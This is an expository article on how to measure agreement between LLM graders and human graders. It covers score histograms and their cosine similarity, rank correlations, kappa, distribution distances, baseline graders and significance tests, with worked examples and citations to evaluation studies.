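# Agreement between LLM grades and human grades: score distributions, cosine similarity and rank correlation

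## Two graders, one set of items: what agreement can mean

An LLM grader is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instructed to give scores. It may score school essays, grant proposals, computer code or the behaviour of another AI model. Researchers also call it an LLM judge or an autograder. Its instructions usually include a rubric, which lists the criteria and the points for each. It gives each item (one essay, answer or transcript) a numerical score.

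Human grading is slow and expensive, and researchers have quickly adopted LLM graders. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on software that generates text. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an LLM grader, but 46% of those from 2025 did, compared with 43% that used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers from 2020 to 2025 that used an LLM grader, only 254 compared its scores with human ones.

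One reason to compare LLM grades with human grades is that LLM graders may be biased. *LLM judges on trial*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists some suspected biases. LLM graders tend to give higher marks to models of their own family, and they can favour long answers, a certain style or certain keywords. Unlike random errors, these biases don't average out over many items. Another reason is that much of what LLMs grade has no answer key. We can test a program by running it, but as Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test*, human judgement defines the correct score for the quality of an essay or a chatbot's reply.

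Researchers often summarize agreement between two graders in one or two numbers. Some compare the distributions of scores, for instance by taking the cosine similarity between the two graders' score histograms (the counts of items at each score). Others use rank correlation to measure how similarly the graders order the items. An LLM grader can do very well on one measure and fail the other because rank correlation depends on which item got which score, and the histograms don't record that.

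### Building a validation set

A validation set is a sample of items that both people and the LLM score, using the same rubric and scale. The researcher draws the items from the kind of material that the LLM will later grade, and keeps the two scores for each item together as paired scores.

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, built such a set from 15 German law exam tasks. They picked three solutions to each task: one by a person working without AI, one by a person working with it, and one by an LLM alone. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. Each task's author also graded the solutions, but the researchers left that fourth grade out of their reliability figures because the author knew the intended solution. The reviewers and the LLM grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, used the same 100-point rubric with ten criteria.

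Reviewers should not see each other's scores or the LLM's. A rater who has seen the LLM's score may move towards it, and the agreement then partly measures the LLM's influence on the rater. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), the human raters never saw anyone else's labels and worked from the exact prompt the LLM had received.

Using the same scale matters, because changing only the scale can modestly change how closely human and LLM grades agree. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six LLMs score 150 items on each of three scales. They measured agreement between the average human and average LLM scores with an intraclass correlation, which falls when one grader scores higher than the other as well as when they rank the items differently. The correlation was 0.85 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.81 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.84 on the 0 to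 100 scale.

Sometimes LLM and human scores can't be paired text by text. *Large Language Models as Evaluators for Scientific Synthesis* (2024) aimed to compare LLM scores with human scores that another team had published, but the format of the data made it impossible to match scores to texts, so the paper had to use average scores for each subject area instead.

### The cross-table of paired scores

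A cross-table shows all the pairs at once. It has a row for each score the person can give and a column for each score the LLM can give. Each cell holds the number of items with that combination. Items that both graders scored the same lie on the diagonal. The row totals are the person's score histogram, and the column totals are the LLM's.

Published tables are often small. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, has a two-by-two table (correct or incorrect) for 300 answers, with 92.67% on the diagonal. A larger table also shows how far apart the scores are when they differ. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an LLM and a panel of experts scored 135 examples on a five-level scale. Their scores matched on only two thirds of the examples, but differed by more than one level on just two.

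Adding up the cells gives the totals, but the totals aren't enough to work out the cells. Suppose a person and three LLM graders, A, B and C, score the same 100 essays as 1, 2 or 3, and each of the four gives 20 ones, 50 twos and 30 threes. The table below gives the counts for A, B and C in that order.

| | LLM score 1 | LLM score 2 | LLM score 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human score 1** | 20 / 4 / 0 | 0 / 10 / 0 | 0 / 6 / 20 | 20 |
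| **Human score 2** | 0 / 10 / 0 | 50 / 25 / 40 | 0 / 15 / 10 | 50 |
| **Human score 3** | 0 / 6 / 20 | 0 / 15 / 10 | 30 / 9 / 0 | 30 |
| **Total** | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

Grader A matches the person on every essay. Grader B ignores the essays and assigns its 20 ones, 50 twos and 30 threes at random. Its counts are what one would expect on average. Grader C nearly reverses the person's order, giving a 3 to all 20 essays the person rated worst and to none of the 30 the person rated best. Any statistic that uses only the totals for each grade is the same for all three graders.

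Even in this small case, the totals leave four of the nine cells free to vary within limits. Once those four are known, the totals fix the other five. On a five-point scale, 16 of the 25 cells are free in this way.

Grader B resembles the random scorer that *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses as the zero point of its proposed agreement scale. That scorer draws each score with a probability equal to the score's overall frequency in the human ratings, so on average it reproduces the human histogram, even though its scores don't depend on the items.

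### Four questions about two graders

"Do they agree?" covers at least four separate questions.

The totals are enough to show whether two graders use the scale alike. Suitable statistics compare the two distributions by the difference in their averages, the difference in their spread, or the similarity of their histograms, measured for example by cosine. Graders A, B and C all score perfectly on these measures.

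Rank correlation, such as Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, measures how closely two graders agree on the order of the items, and calculating it requires both grades for each item. A's order matches the person's exactly, B's is unrelated to it, and C's is the reverse. According to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), rank correlation is the only useful measure of accuracy for that purpose, because LLM scores have different averages and spreads from the experts' and funders use the scores to rank proposals. Anyone who wants the human scale can rescale the LLM scores afterwards. That seems right as long as people use only the ranking, but it stops being right when they compare raw LLM scores with a fixed pass mark.

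Exact agreement is the share of items to which both graders give the same score. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct this agreement for chance, and the mean absolute error gives the average size of the difference between the two scores. Exact agreement is 100% for A, 38% for B and 40% for C. C does slightly better than random assignment, even though its order is nearly reversed, because so many essays have middle scores. Conversely, a grader that gives every item one point more than the person did has a perfect rank order but an exact agreement of zero.

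Agreement can mean that two graders' scores lead to the same decision. To measure this, the researcher splits the table of scores at the pass mark or funding line, which leaves two rows and two columns, and counts the items that both graders put on the same side (or computes kappa on the smaller table). If a score of 3 wins a prize, grader B gives prizes to 9 of the person's 30 winners and grader C gives prizes to none of them. With a pass mark of 3, the grader that adds a point changes the outcome only for items that the person scored 2, so the share of decisions it changes equals the share of items with that score.

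On the German law exams, different measures of agreement gave very different results. Averaged over all 45 solutions, the LLM grader's scores and the human reviewers' scores differed by 0.01 points out of 100. On individual solutions, the LLM's score differed from the reviewers' average by a mean of 10.8 points, but the scores that were too high and too low cancelled out. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.76, and kappa for pass or fail was 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Nagl and colleagues give a reason for reporting all of these measures. A grader whose scores are all off by the same amount can correlate highly with human graders even when its scores are far from theirs, and a high correlation does not guarantee agreement at the pass mark.

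Testing organisations were using several statistics together to compare machine and human scores long before LLMs. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual rules of thumb for automated essay scoring, which date from 2012. Weighted kappa between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70 and less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters, and the average scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations. These checks can miss problems. The same memorandum mentions a test question with excellent results on two of the measures, a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a difference in averages of 0.01, but the machine scores were poor predictors of the average score that many human raters would have given (0.25 on a measure with a maximum of 1).

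### Human agreement as the yardstick

Whether a correlation of 0.76 is good depends on how well people agree with one another on the same task. Omar and colleagues note that individual raters also depart from the majority view, so even a human would not match it perfectly, and how close a human would come varies by task. For the law exams, the highest and lowest of the three blind grades for a solution differed by 23.9 points on average. An average difference of 10.8 points from the mean of the three grades looks less alarming next to that, though a range and a distance from the mean are not directly comparable.

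One test of an LLM grader is whether its agreement with humans falls within the range of agreement among humans. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of human raters, and counted an LLM as human-like if its average kappa with the raters was within one standard deviation of that. The LLMs that qualified had average kappas between 0.781 and 0.816.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) goes further and treats human agreement as the practical ceiling for an automated grader, but a grader can correlate with a human rater more strongly than two human raters correlate with each other. Suppose that each rater's score is a shared judgement plus that rater's own random error. Both errors lower the correlation between two raters, but only one lowers the correlation between a rater and an error-free grader. If two raters correlate at 0.40, a grader that matched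 the shared judgement exactly would correlate with either of them at about 0.63, the square root of 0.40.

Agreement also depends on whether the LLM is compared with one person or with the average of several. Averaging cancels random error, so an average is easier to agree with. If two raters correlate at 0.40 with each other, a third rater who is no better than them would correlate at about 0.48 with their average. An LLM compared with that average can therefore exceed the human-human correlation of 0.40 without being any better than a person.

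Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, showed how much rater error can change measured agreement. They simulated scores for 10,000 responses whose true scores were known. The correlation between one set of automated scores and the average of two raters was 0.69 with noisy raters and 0.86 with careful ones. Subtracting human-human agreement did not remove the effect of rater error, because the difference ranged from 0.05 to 0.30 and was largest with the noisiest raters. As more raters were averaged, up to 50, the results approached the machine's true performance. This works because the simulated errors were random; a bias shared by all the raters would remain in the average no matter how many there were.

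Comparing with an average is still sensible if the aim is to capture the judgement that people share, and Li and colleagues use the mean of their twelve raters for that reason. But each human rater must then be compared with an average too. He and colleagues compared an LLM, Mistral Large, with nine students who had rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. The LLM agreed with the median student rating at an alpha of 0.28, and the students agreed with one another at 0.23, so the LLM seemed to be ahead. But when He and colleagues held out each student in turn and compared that student with the median of the other eight, agreement was 0.40. This was higher than the LLM's 0.28, although the difference was not statistically significant on 124 items.

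Tests of whether an LLM can replace a human rater build in this like-for-like comparison. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the LLM with each human rater in turn, with some allowance for its lower cost, and the LLM passes if it beats at least half of them. Omar and colleagues devised a version for data in which different people scored different items. It draws, say, three human scores for each item, replaces one with the LLM's score, and checks whether agreement among the three drops by more than a small margin. They tried 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each used its best prompting method, and the outcome depended mainly on the task. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there may be too little agreement for an LLM to preserve.

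## What cosine similarity between two score histograms measures

The histogram cosine treats each grader's score histogram as a list of counts and measures how close the two lists are to being proportional. On a scale from 1 to 5, let p₁ to p₅ be the human counts and q₁ to q₅ the LLM's. Then

cosine = (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + p₄q₄ + p₅q₅) ÷ (√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²) × √(q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + q₄² + q₅²))

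Geometrically, each list is an arrow in five-dimensional space, and the formula gives the cosine of the angle between the two arrows.

Suppose a person grades 100 essays and gives 10 ones, 20 twos, 40 threes, 20 fours and 10 fives. A more generous LLM gives the same essays no ones, 10 twos, 40 threes, 35 fours and 15 fives. The numerator of the cosine similarity is 10 × 0 + 20 × 10 + 40 × 40 + 20 × 35 + 10 × 15 = 2,650. The squares of the person's counts add up to 2,600 and those of the LLM's counts to 3,150, so the denominator is √2,600 × √3,150, or about 2,862. The cosine similarity is therefore about 0.93, even though the LLM's average score is 3.55 and the person's is 3.00, a gap of 0.55 points on a five-point scale.

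*Semantics at an Angle* (Kisung You, 2025) traces the popularity of cosine similarity to document search in the 1970s. Search systems stored each document as a list of word counts. A long document and a short one on the same subject have very different counts but similar proportions, and the cosine depends only on the proportions. The histogram cosine uses the same formula, with scores in place of words and graders in place of documents.

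### Properties of the histogram cosine

Counts are never negative, so the cosine of two histograms can't fall below 0. It equals 0 only when no score appears in both histograms. It can't exceed 1, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and it equals 1 only when the two histograms are proportional.

Multiplying all of one grader's counts by the same number leaves the cosine unchanged. Researchers can therefore use counts or percentages and compare 100 human grades with 10,000 LLM grades. The drawback is that the cosine doesn't reflect sample size, so a value of 0.98 could come from twenty essays or twenty thousand.

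The tallest bars have the most influence because the formula multiplies and squares the counts. In the example above, the threes make up 40% of the person's scores but contribute 1,600 of the 2,650 in the numerator, or 60%. This matters most when the scores you care about are rare. Suppose a person gives 90 essays a 5 and 10 essays a 1, and an LLM gives all 100 a 5. The cosine is 0.994, although the LLM missed all 10 bad essays.

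On long scales, the cosine also depends on how the researcher groups the scores. If a person's marks out of 100 are all between 71 and 74 and the LLM gives only 70 or 75, the cosine is 0 when the histogram has one bar per mark. With one bar for every ten marks, all the scores fall into the bar for 70 to 79 and the cosine is 1. A histogram cosine on a 100-point scale therefore means little unless the researcher states the bar width.

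### Three pairings of the same histograms

Graders A, B and C in the previous section had identical score totals but very different cross-tables. The same can happen on the five-point scale. A person and an LLM each grade 100 essays, and each gives 10 ones, 20 twos, 40 threes, 20 fours and 10 fives. The histogram cosine is 2,600 ÷ 2,600 = 1. The table compares three ways the LLM could have distributed its scores among the essays and includes Spearman's rho, which runs from 1 for the same order to -1 for the reverse.

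| How the LLM's scores relate to the person's | Histogram cosine | Exact agreement | Average difference in points | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical on every essay | 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Independent of the person's | 1 | 26% | 1.2 | 0 |
| Reversed (1 becomes 5, 2 becomes 4) | 1 | 40% | 1.6 | -1 |

The figures for independent scores are expected values. The chance that both graders give an essay a 1 is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Adding the chances of a match at the other scores gives 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.26. In the reversed case, the only matches are the 40 essays that both graders scored 3. As with grader C, these middle scores raise exact agreement above the level for independent scores, so exact agreement alone is a poor supplement to the histogram cosine. Rho and the average difference both rank the reversed grader last.

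Swapping the LLM's scores on any two essays leaves its histogram unchanged. Enough swaps can turn the identical pairing into the reversed one, and along the way rho takes many intermediate values while the cosine stays at 1.

### Limits that histograms set on exact agreement

The histograms still limit how high or low exact agreement can be. These limits are easier to work out using shares, where p₁ is the share of items the person gave a 1 and q₁ is the share the LLM gave a 1.

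The number of items that both graders scored 4 can't be larger than the number of fours that either of them gave. The same holds for every score, so exact agreement is at most the sum of the smaller shares:

highest possible agreement = min(p₁, q₁) + min(p₂, q₂) + … + min(p₅, q₅)

The two histograms set a lower limit on exact agreement. If the person gave a 5 to 90% of the essays and the LLM gave a 5 to 95%, at least 85% must have received a 5 from both, because 90% and 95% add up to 85 points more than 100%. In general, if the person gave a particular score to a fraction p of the essays and the LLM gave it to a fraction q, exact agreement is at least p + q − 1. The lower limit is the largest of these values across all scores, or zero if they are all negative.

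For the generous LLM in the first example, the upper limit on exact agreement is 0 + 10 + 40 + 20 + 10 = 80%, so at least a fifth of its scores must differ from the person's, however the scores are paired. The lower limit is zero.

When both histograms are 10, 20, 40, 20, 10, their cosine similarity is 1, but exact agreement can be as low as 0% or as high as 100%. It is 0% if the LLM gives a 3 to every essay that the person scored 2 or 4, splits the person's threes evenly between 2 and 4, and swaps the ones and fives.

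The limits are much narrower when both graders use one score most of the time. If a person fails 10 of 100 essays and an LLM fails 5, exact agreement must lie between 85% and 95%. Even 85% would look respectable in a report, although it would mean that the LLM failed none of the ten essays that the person failed.

A researcher can thus conclude from dissimilar histograms that exact agreement is low, but can't conclude from similar ones that it is high. In practice, similar histograms and high agreement may still occur together. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), a study of LLM graders in software engineering, found that the grading methods closest to human judgement also came closest to the human score distribution. This is a pattern among the methods it tested, and a researcher can't infer from it that a new grader with a cosine of 0.99 is also close to human judgement.

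### Distances between distributions

The histogram cosine treats scores as unordered labels. Suppose a person gives half of the items a 4 and half a 5. One LLM gives half a 3 and half a 4, and another gives half a 1 and half a 4. The cosine with the person's histogram is 0.5 for both LLMs, even though most people would say the second is further off. Each LLM shares only the score 4 with the person, and whether its other score is 3 or 1 doesn't affect the result.

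Unlike cosine similarity, the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, depends on the order of the scores. It is the smallest average number of points per item that scores must move to turn one histogram into the other. Suppose the human grades are half fours and half fives. If the LLM grades are half threes and half fours, the distance is one, because raising every score by one point makes the histograms match. If the LLM grades are half ones and half fours, the distance is two, because half of the scores can move four points, from 1 to 5, while the rest stay put. On an ordered scale, the distance can be computed by taking the absolute difference between the two graders' shares of items at or below each score, then adding up these differences.

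Researchers also use several other distances. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, and it equals 1 minus the highest exact agreement the two histograms allow. The Hellinger distance is √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two histograms' shares at score i. The sum in this formula is the cosine similarity between the square roots of the shares, which makes the tall bars less dominant. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the two histograms differ from their average. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) notes that it is the same whichever histogram comes first and that it lies between 0 and 1 if the logarithms have base 2.

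The table gives all five measures for the examples so far. For the cosine, higher means more similar. For the distances, lower does.

| Human scores | LLM scores | Cosine | Total variation | Hellinger | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 4, half 5 | Half 3, half 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Half 4, half 5 | Half 1, half 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
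| 10, 20, 40, 20, 10 | 0, 10, 40, 35, 15 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0, 90 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Only the Wasserstein distance distinguishes the LLM that gives threes from the one that gives ones. It also has the advantage of being measured in points on the grading scale. For the generous LLM it is 0.55, the same as the gap between the two averages. The distance always equals that gap when one grader's histogram is shifted in a single direction from the other's. It assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which isn't true on some rubrics.

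*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) chose the Wasserstein distance partly because a common alternative, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, changes when the two distributions are swapped and is undefined when they don't overlap. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition in predicting how several people will label the same item, used the Wasserstein distance for ordered scales and the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance, for some of its other data.

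The measures can also give very different impressions of the same data. In the table, the generous LLM's Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.08 looks nearly perfect on a scale from 0 to 1, but at least 20 of its 100 scores must differ from the person's. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports a similar contrast for LLMs that predicted how a population of security experts would answer survey questions. The predictions looked close to the experts' real answers by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but for most of the models the fit was much worse on a score built on chi-square. Chi-square divides each squared difference by the expected frequency, so errors on rarely chosen answers count for more.

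None of these distances solves the pairing problem: for the reversed grader, all of them are zero.

### Baseline graders and the meaning of "high"

Two unrelated lists of positive numbers usually have a cosine far above 0, so 0 is not a natural baseline for their cosine as it is for a correlation. Tessari, Yao and Hogan (2024), in *Surpassing Cosine Similarity for Multidimensional Comparisons*, generated pairs of lists with random entries between 0 and 1. As the lists grew longer, the average cosine settled at about 0.75, because the product of two such random numbers averages 1/4, the square of one averages 1/3, and 1/4 divided by 1/3 is 0.75. When the entries could also be negative, the average approached 0.

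A baseline grader, which assigns scores without reading the items, is a better comparison for grading than 0.75, because score histograms aren't random lists of this kind. A constant grader always gives the same score, a uniform grader uses every score equally often, and a shuffled grader, like grader B, assigns the person's own scores at random. The next table gives the cosine between each baseline grader's histogram and each of three human histograms. The constant grader is set to the person's most common score, or to any score if the human histogram is flat.

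| Human scores, 1 to 5 | Constant grader | Uniform grader | Shuffled grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 20, 40, 20, 10 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0, 90 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1 |

No single threshold for a "high" cosine works for every human histogram. If the human histogram is flat, an LLM with a cosine of 0.90 has a lower cosine than a grader that spreads its scores evenly. If the histogram peaks in the middle, the LLM's cosine is slightly higher than that grader's. If 90% of the human scores are fives, the LLM's cosine is lower than that of a grader that always gives a 5. Histograms this lopsided occur in real data. According to figures in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, 89% of the human consistency scores in SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, are fives, so a grader that always gives a 5 would reach a cosine of 0.996.

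Some LLM graders give nearly the same score to every item. *Human or AI?* (2025) compared an AI grader's scores with instructors' scores on a design course. On one criterion, the AI's scores stayed around 4.0 while the instructors' varied. The two agreed exactly on 20% of the items, and Cohen's kappa was -0.026, about what chance would produce.

Baselines can be hard to beat even when the comparison is stricter. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) had people and seven LLMs judge 798 adjective-noun pairs, using questions like the one in its title with five possible answers. It compared the distributions of human and LLM answers separately for each pair. On pairs whose adjective typically cancels the noun, as "fake" does in "fake gun", a uniform baseline had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.20 from the human answers. Five of the seven LLMs had a higher divergence. The models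 date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well do better, but without the baseline a reader could not tell that a divergence of 0.26 was a poor result.

A shuffled grader's cosine is always exactly 1, so no LLM can beat this baseline. Dividing the items into groups and comparing the histograms within each group partly solves this problem. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with data from a 2010 experiment in which Korean consumers chose instant noodles under various conditions. It tested whether LLMs could reproduce the human choices in each condition, and included a baseline that always copied the human distribution pooled across conditions. For the number of packs bought, no LLM beat that baseline, and even models that matched the human averages well could end up further from the human distribution. A researcher validating an essay grader could compare histograms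 for each essay topic or school year. A grader that shuffled scores across all the essays would then fail wherever the groups differ in quality. Shuffling within a group would still go undetected, and as the groups shrink towards a single item, the method becomes a comparison of paired scores.

The similarity between two sets of human scores can also serve as a benchmark. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) studied LLMs that answered psychological questionnaires in place of people. It split the human answers into random halves and measured the Wasserstein distance between them. On a scale for belief in a just world, the halves were 0.05 apart, with a 95% range of 0.02 to 0.09. The LLM answers were on average 0.19 away from the human ones, but this distance ranged from 0.04 to 0.36 depending on the model and its settings. The best configurations were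 about as close to the human data as the two human halves were to each other, and a researcher free to choose a configuration could report a distance almost anywhere in that range. For grading, the equivalent benchmark is the cosine similarity between the score histograms of two people who graded the same items.

### Intervals and tests

A histogram cosine from a validation set is an estimate that would differ for another sample of items, and the bootstrap estimates by how much. The researcher draws items at random with replacement from the validation set until the new sample is as large as the original, builds both histograms from it and calculates their cosine. After many repetitions, the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the cosines is a 95% interval.

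The two scores for an item must stay together in each bootstrap draw. Hard essays tend to lower both graders' scores, so chance differences between samples affect both histograms in similar ways, and resampling the graders separately would lose that connection. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan et al., 2026) used a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples to compare LLM graders with one another on a coaching program for dental hygiene students. The choice of what to resample also matters. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for testing LLM graders, resamples instructions to measure agreement on individual answers and models to measure agreement on a ranking of models. By the same logic, if each student wrote five essays, the researcher should draw students and keep each student's essays together.

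A cosine can't exceed 1, so when two graders have the same long-run score distribution, sampling error can only lower the cosine between their histograms. Suppose both graders follow the 10, 20, 40, 20, 10 pattern in the long run but score independently of each other. Their average cosine is about 0.97 on a sample of 100 items and only a little over 0.9 on 30 items. A bootstrap interval that lies entirely below 1 is therefore no evidence that the graders use the scale differently.

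A permutation test deals with that question directly. If the two graders use the scale in the same way, it shouldn't matter which score in each pair carries the label "human" and which the label "LLM". So the researcher tosses a coin for each item, swaps the two labels if it comes up heads, and recalculates the cosine. After several thousand rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds in which the cosine was as low as the real one or lower. (Strictly, the test assumes that the whole cross-table is symmetrical, which is a little more than equal totals. The Stuart-Maxwell test, an older method, works with the totals directly.)

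Suppose an LLM gave all 100 essays a 5, while a person gave 90 of them a 5 and ten a 1. The cosine similarity between the two histograms is 0.994. If a coin flip decides whether to swap the two scores on each essay, only swaps on the ten essays where the scores differ can change the histograms. The cosine is as low as 0.994 only if none or all ten of those are swapped, which has a chance of 2 in 1,024. The p-value is therefore 0.002, so the histograms differ significantly even though their cosine rounds to 0.99.

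A test that finds no difference between graders is weak evidence that they are equivalent. DeShong and colleagues warn that "not distinguishable" in their results means only that they detected no difference. With few items, the test can miss even large differences. However many items there are, graders with equal histograms can disagree about every one.

*AI-Educational Development Loop (AI-EDL)* (2025) compared grades with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also works on pairs and checks whether one grader's scores tend to be higher. The teacher's grades were significantly higher than the AI's. The students' grades for themselves did not differ significantly from the teacher's final grades, and the paper took this as a sign of close agreement. But grades that are too high and too low can cancel out, as they did on the German law exams, so a nonsignificant difference doesn't show close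 agreement. The reversed grader in the earlier example would get a p-value of 1 on both this test and the permutation test.

### Other cosines in research on LLM graders

When a paper reports "cosine similarity" between human and LLM grading, the term may refer to something else, such as the cosine of two lists of scores with one entry per item instead of one per score level. This version depends on how the scores are paired, but it can stay high even when the graders disagree, because all the scores are positive. For the 100 essays with identical histograms, it is 1 when the scores match, about 0.88 when they are independent and about 0.76 when they are reversed.

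Subtracting each grader's average from its scores before taking the cosine removes this problem, and the three values become 1, 0 and -1. The result is then Pearson's correlation coefficient. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) uses this to express agreement as an angle. It compares LLM graders with the average of two human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. For linguistic acceptability, the angle was 75.4° for the LLMs and 64.4° for a third human rater. Both angles are wide, so the LLM angle is hard to interpret without the human one. The paper also compares its angles with those from randomly permuted scores, because the angle between two long, unrelated lists is nearly always close to 90°.

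The other possibility is the cosine between written explanations. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) used this method to compare one rater's reasons for each score with those of several LLMs, on 30 pieces of writing by American students of Chinese. The reasons were generally less alike when the scores matched than when they differed. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average cosine was 0.57 when its score equalled the rater's and 0.62 when the scores were a point apart. For GPT-3.5, the averages were 0.46 and 0.54. With so few pieces of writing, the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that similar reasons went with equal scores.

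*Disagreement as Data* (2026) found such a link in a larger dataset of 9,746 pairs of explanations from LLM agents that assigned labels such as "Greeting" and "Guiding Feedback". The more similar two explanations were, the more likely their labels were to match, with a correlation of 0.54. But the cosine averaged 0.86 even among pairs that disagreed on both the label and the reasoning. As with histograms, a seemingly high cosine may therefore be typical of disagreement.

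### How often researchers use the histogram cosine

Published validations of LLM graders rarely, if ever, report a histogram cosine, and the usual lists of methods omit it. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a broad survey of the field, lists accuracy, three kinds of correlation, Cohen's kappa and the intraclass correlation as measures for comparing LLM and human judgements. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists much the same measures as common in medical studies, along with raw agreement and a few others. The meta-analysis *Differences between human and AI scoring* gives percentage agreement, correlations and kappa as the standard techniques for human raters in language testing. All of these measures require paired scores, except the win counts in some medical studies, which record how often one system's answers beat another's.

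When researchers who validate graders compare distributions, they tend to use a measure other than cosine similarity and report it alongside paired measures. DeShong and colleagues, for example, calculated the Wasserstein distance together with Spearman's rho, exact agreement and the share of scores within one point.

Comparing histograms is more common in research that uses LLMs to simulate survey respondents. These studies often aim to predict what share of a population will give each answer, and a simulated respondent may have no human counterpart. A distance between histograms then measures how far the predicted shares are from the actual ones. When individual counterparts do exist, researchers can also compare individual answers. *LLM-Mirror* (2024) compared the frequencies of LLM and human answers using Jensen-Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance, and also tested whether the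 LLM's answer for each respondent fell on the same side of a seven-point scale as the person's own answer.

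## What rank correlation and agreement coefficients measure

Rank correlations and agreement coefficients all use paired scores, but they are sensitive to different kinds of mismatch. To compare them on the same data, suppose a person and an LLM each grade the same six essays from 1 to 5. In the table, rank 1 is the lowest, and essays with equal scores each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

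| Essay | Person's score | LLM's score | Person's rank | LLM's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| T | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 2 |
| U | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau-b

Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks instead of scores. The calculation subtracts the average rank, 3.5, from every rank, multiplies the two differences for each essay, and adds up the products, which gives 10. The squared differences add up to 16.5 for the person and 15 for the LLM, so rho is 10 ÷ √(16.5 × 15), or 0.64.

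Kendall's tau compares essays two at a time. Six essays make 15 pairs. Both graders put the same essay higher in eight pairs, which statisticians call concordant. They disagree about one pair, R and T, which is discordant. The person gives equal scores in two of the other pairs, and the LLM does so in four. Tau-b, a common version of the statistic, allows for these ties:

tau-b = (C − D) ÷ √((C + D + T₁) × (C + D + T₂))

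C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the person's grades, and T₂ is the number tied only in the LLM's grades. Here tau-b is (8 − 1) ÷ √(11 × 13), or 0.59.

Tau is easier to interpret than rho. When there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs that the graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.60 then means that they agree on the order of 80% of pairs and disagree on 20%.

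Pearson's r on the raw scores is 0.70. Pearson's r depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, so it is sensitive to outliers. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an invented example in which one extreme point raises r to 0.99 while Kendall's tau is 0.82. On a 100-point exam, a few blank answers that both graders scored 0 could also raise r.

### Ties on a five-point scale

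With more than five items on a five-point scale, some must have equal scores. Suppose a person grades 100 essays and gives 10 ones, 20 twos, 40 threes, 20 fours and 10 fives. A quarter of all pairs are then ties. The original version of tau divides C − D by the total number of pairs, so an LLM that copied the person's scores exactly would get a tau of only 0.75, although its tau-b would be 1.

But tau-b reaches 1 only if both graders tie the same pairs. Suppose an LLM gives each of those 100 essays a different mark out of 100 and never contradicts the person's order. Tau-b is then 0.86 and rho is 0.96. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, prefer Goodman and Kruskal's gamma for this reason. Gamma is (C − D) ÷ (C + D), which leaves out ties, so it would be 1 here.

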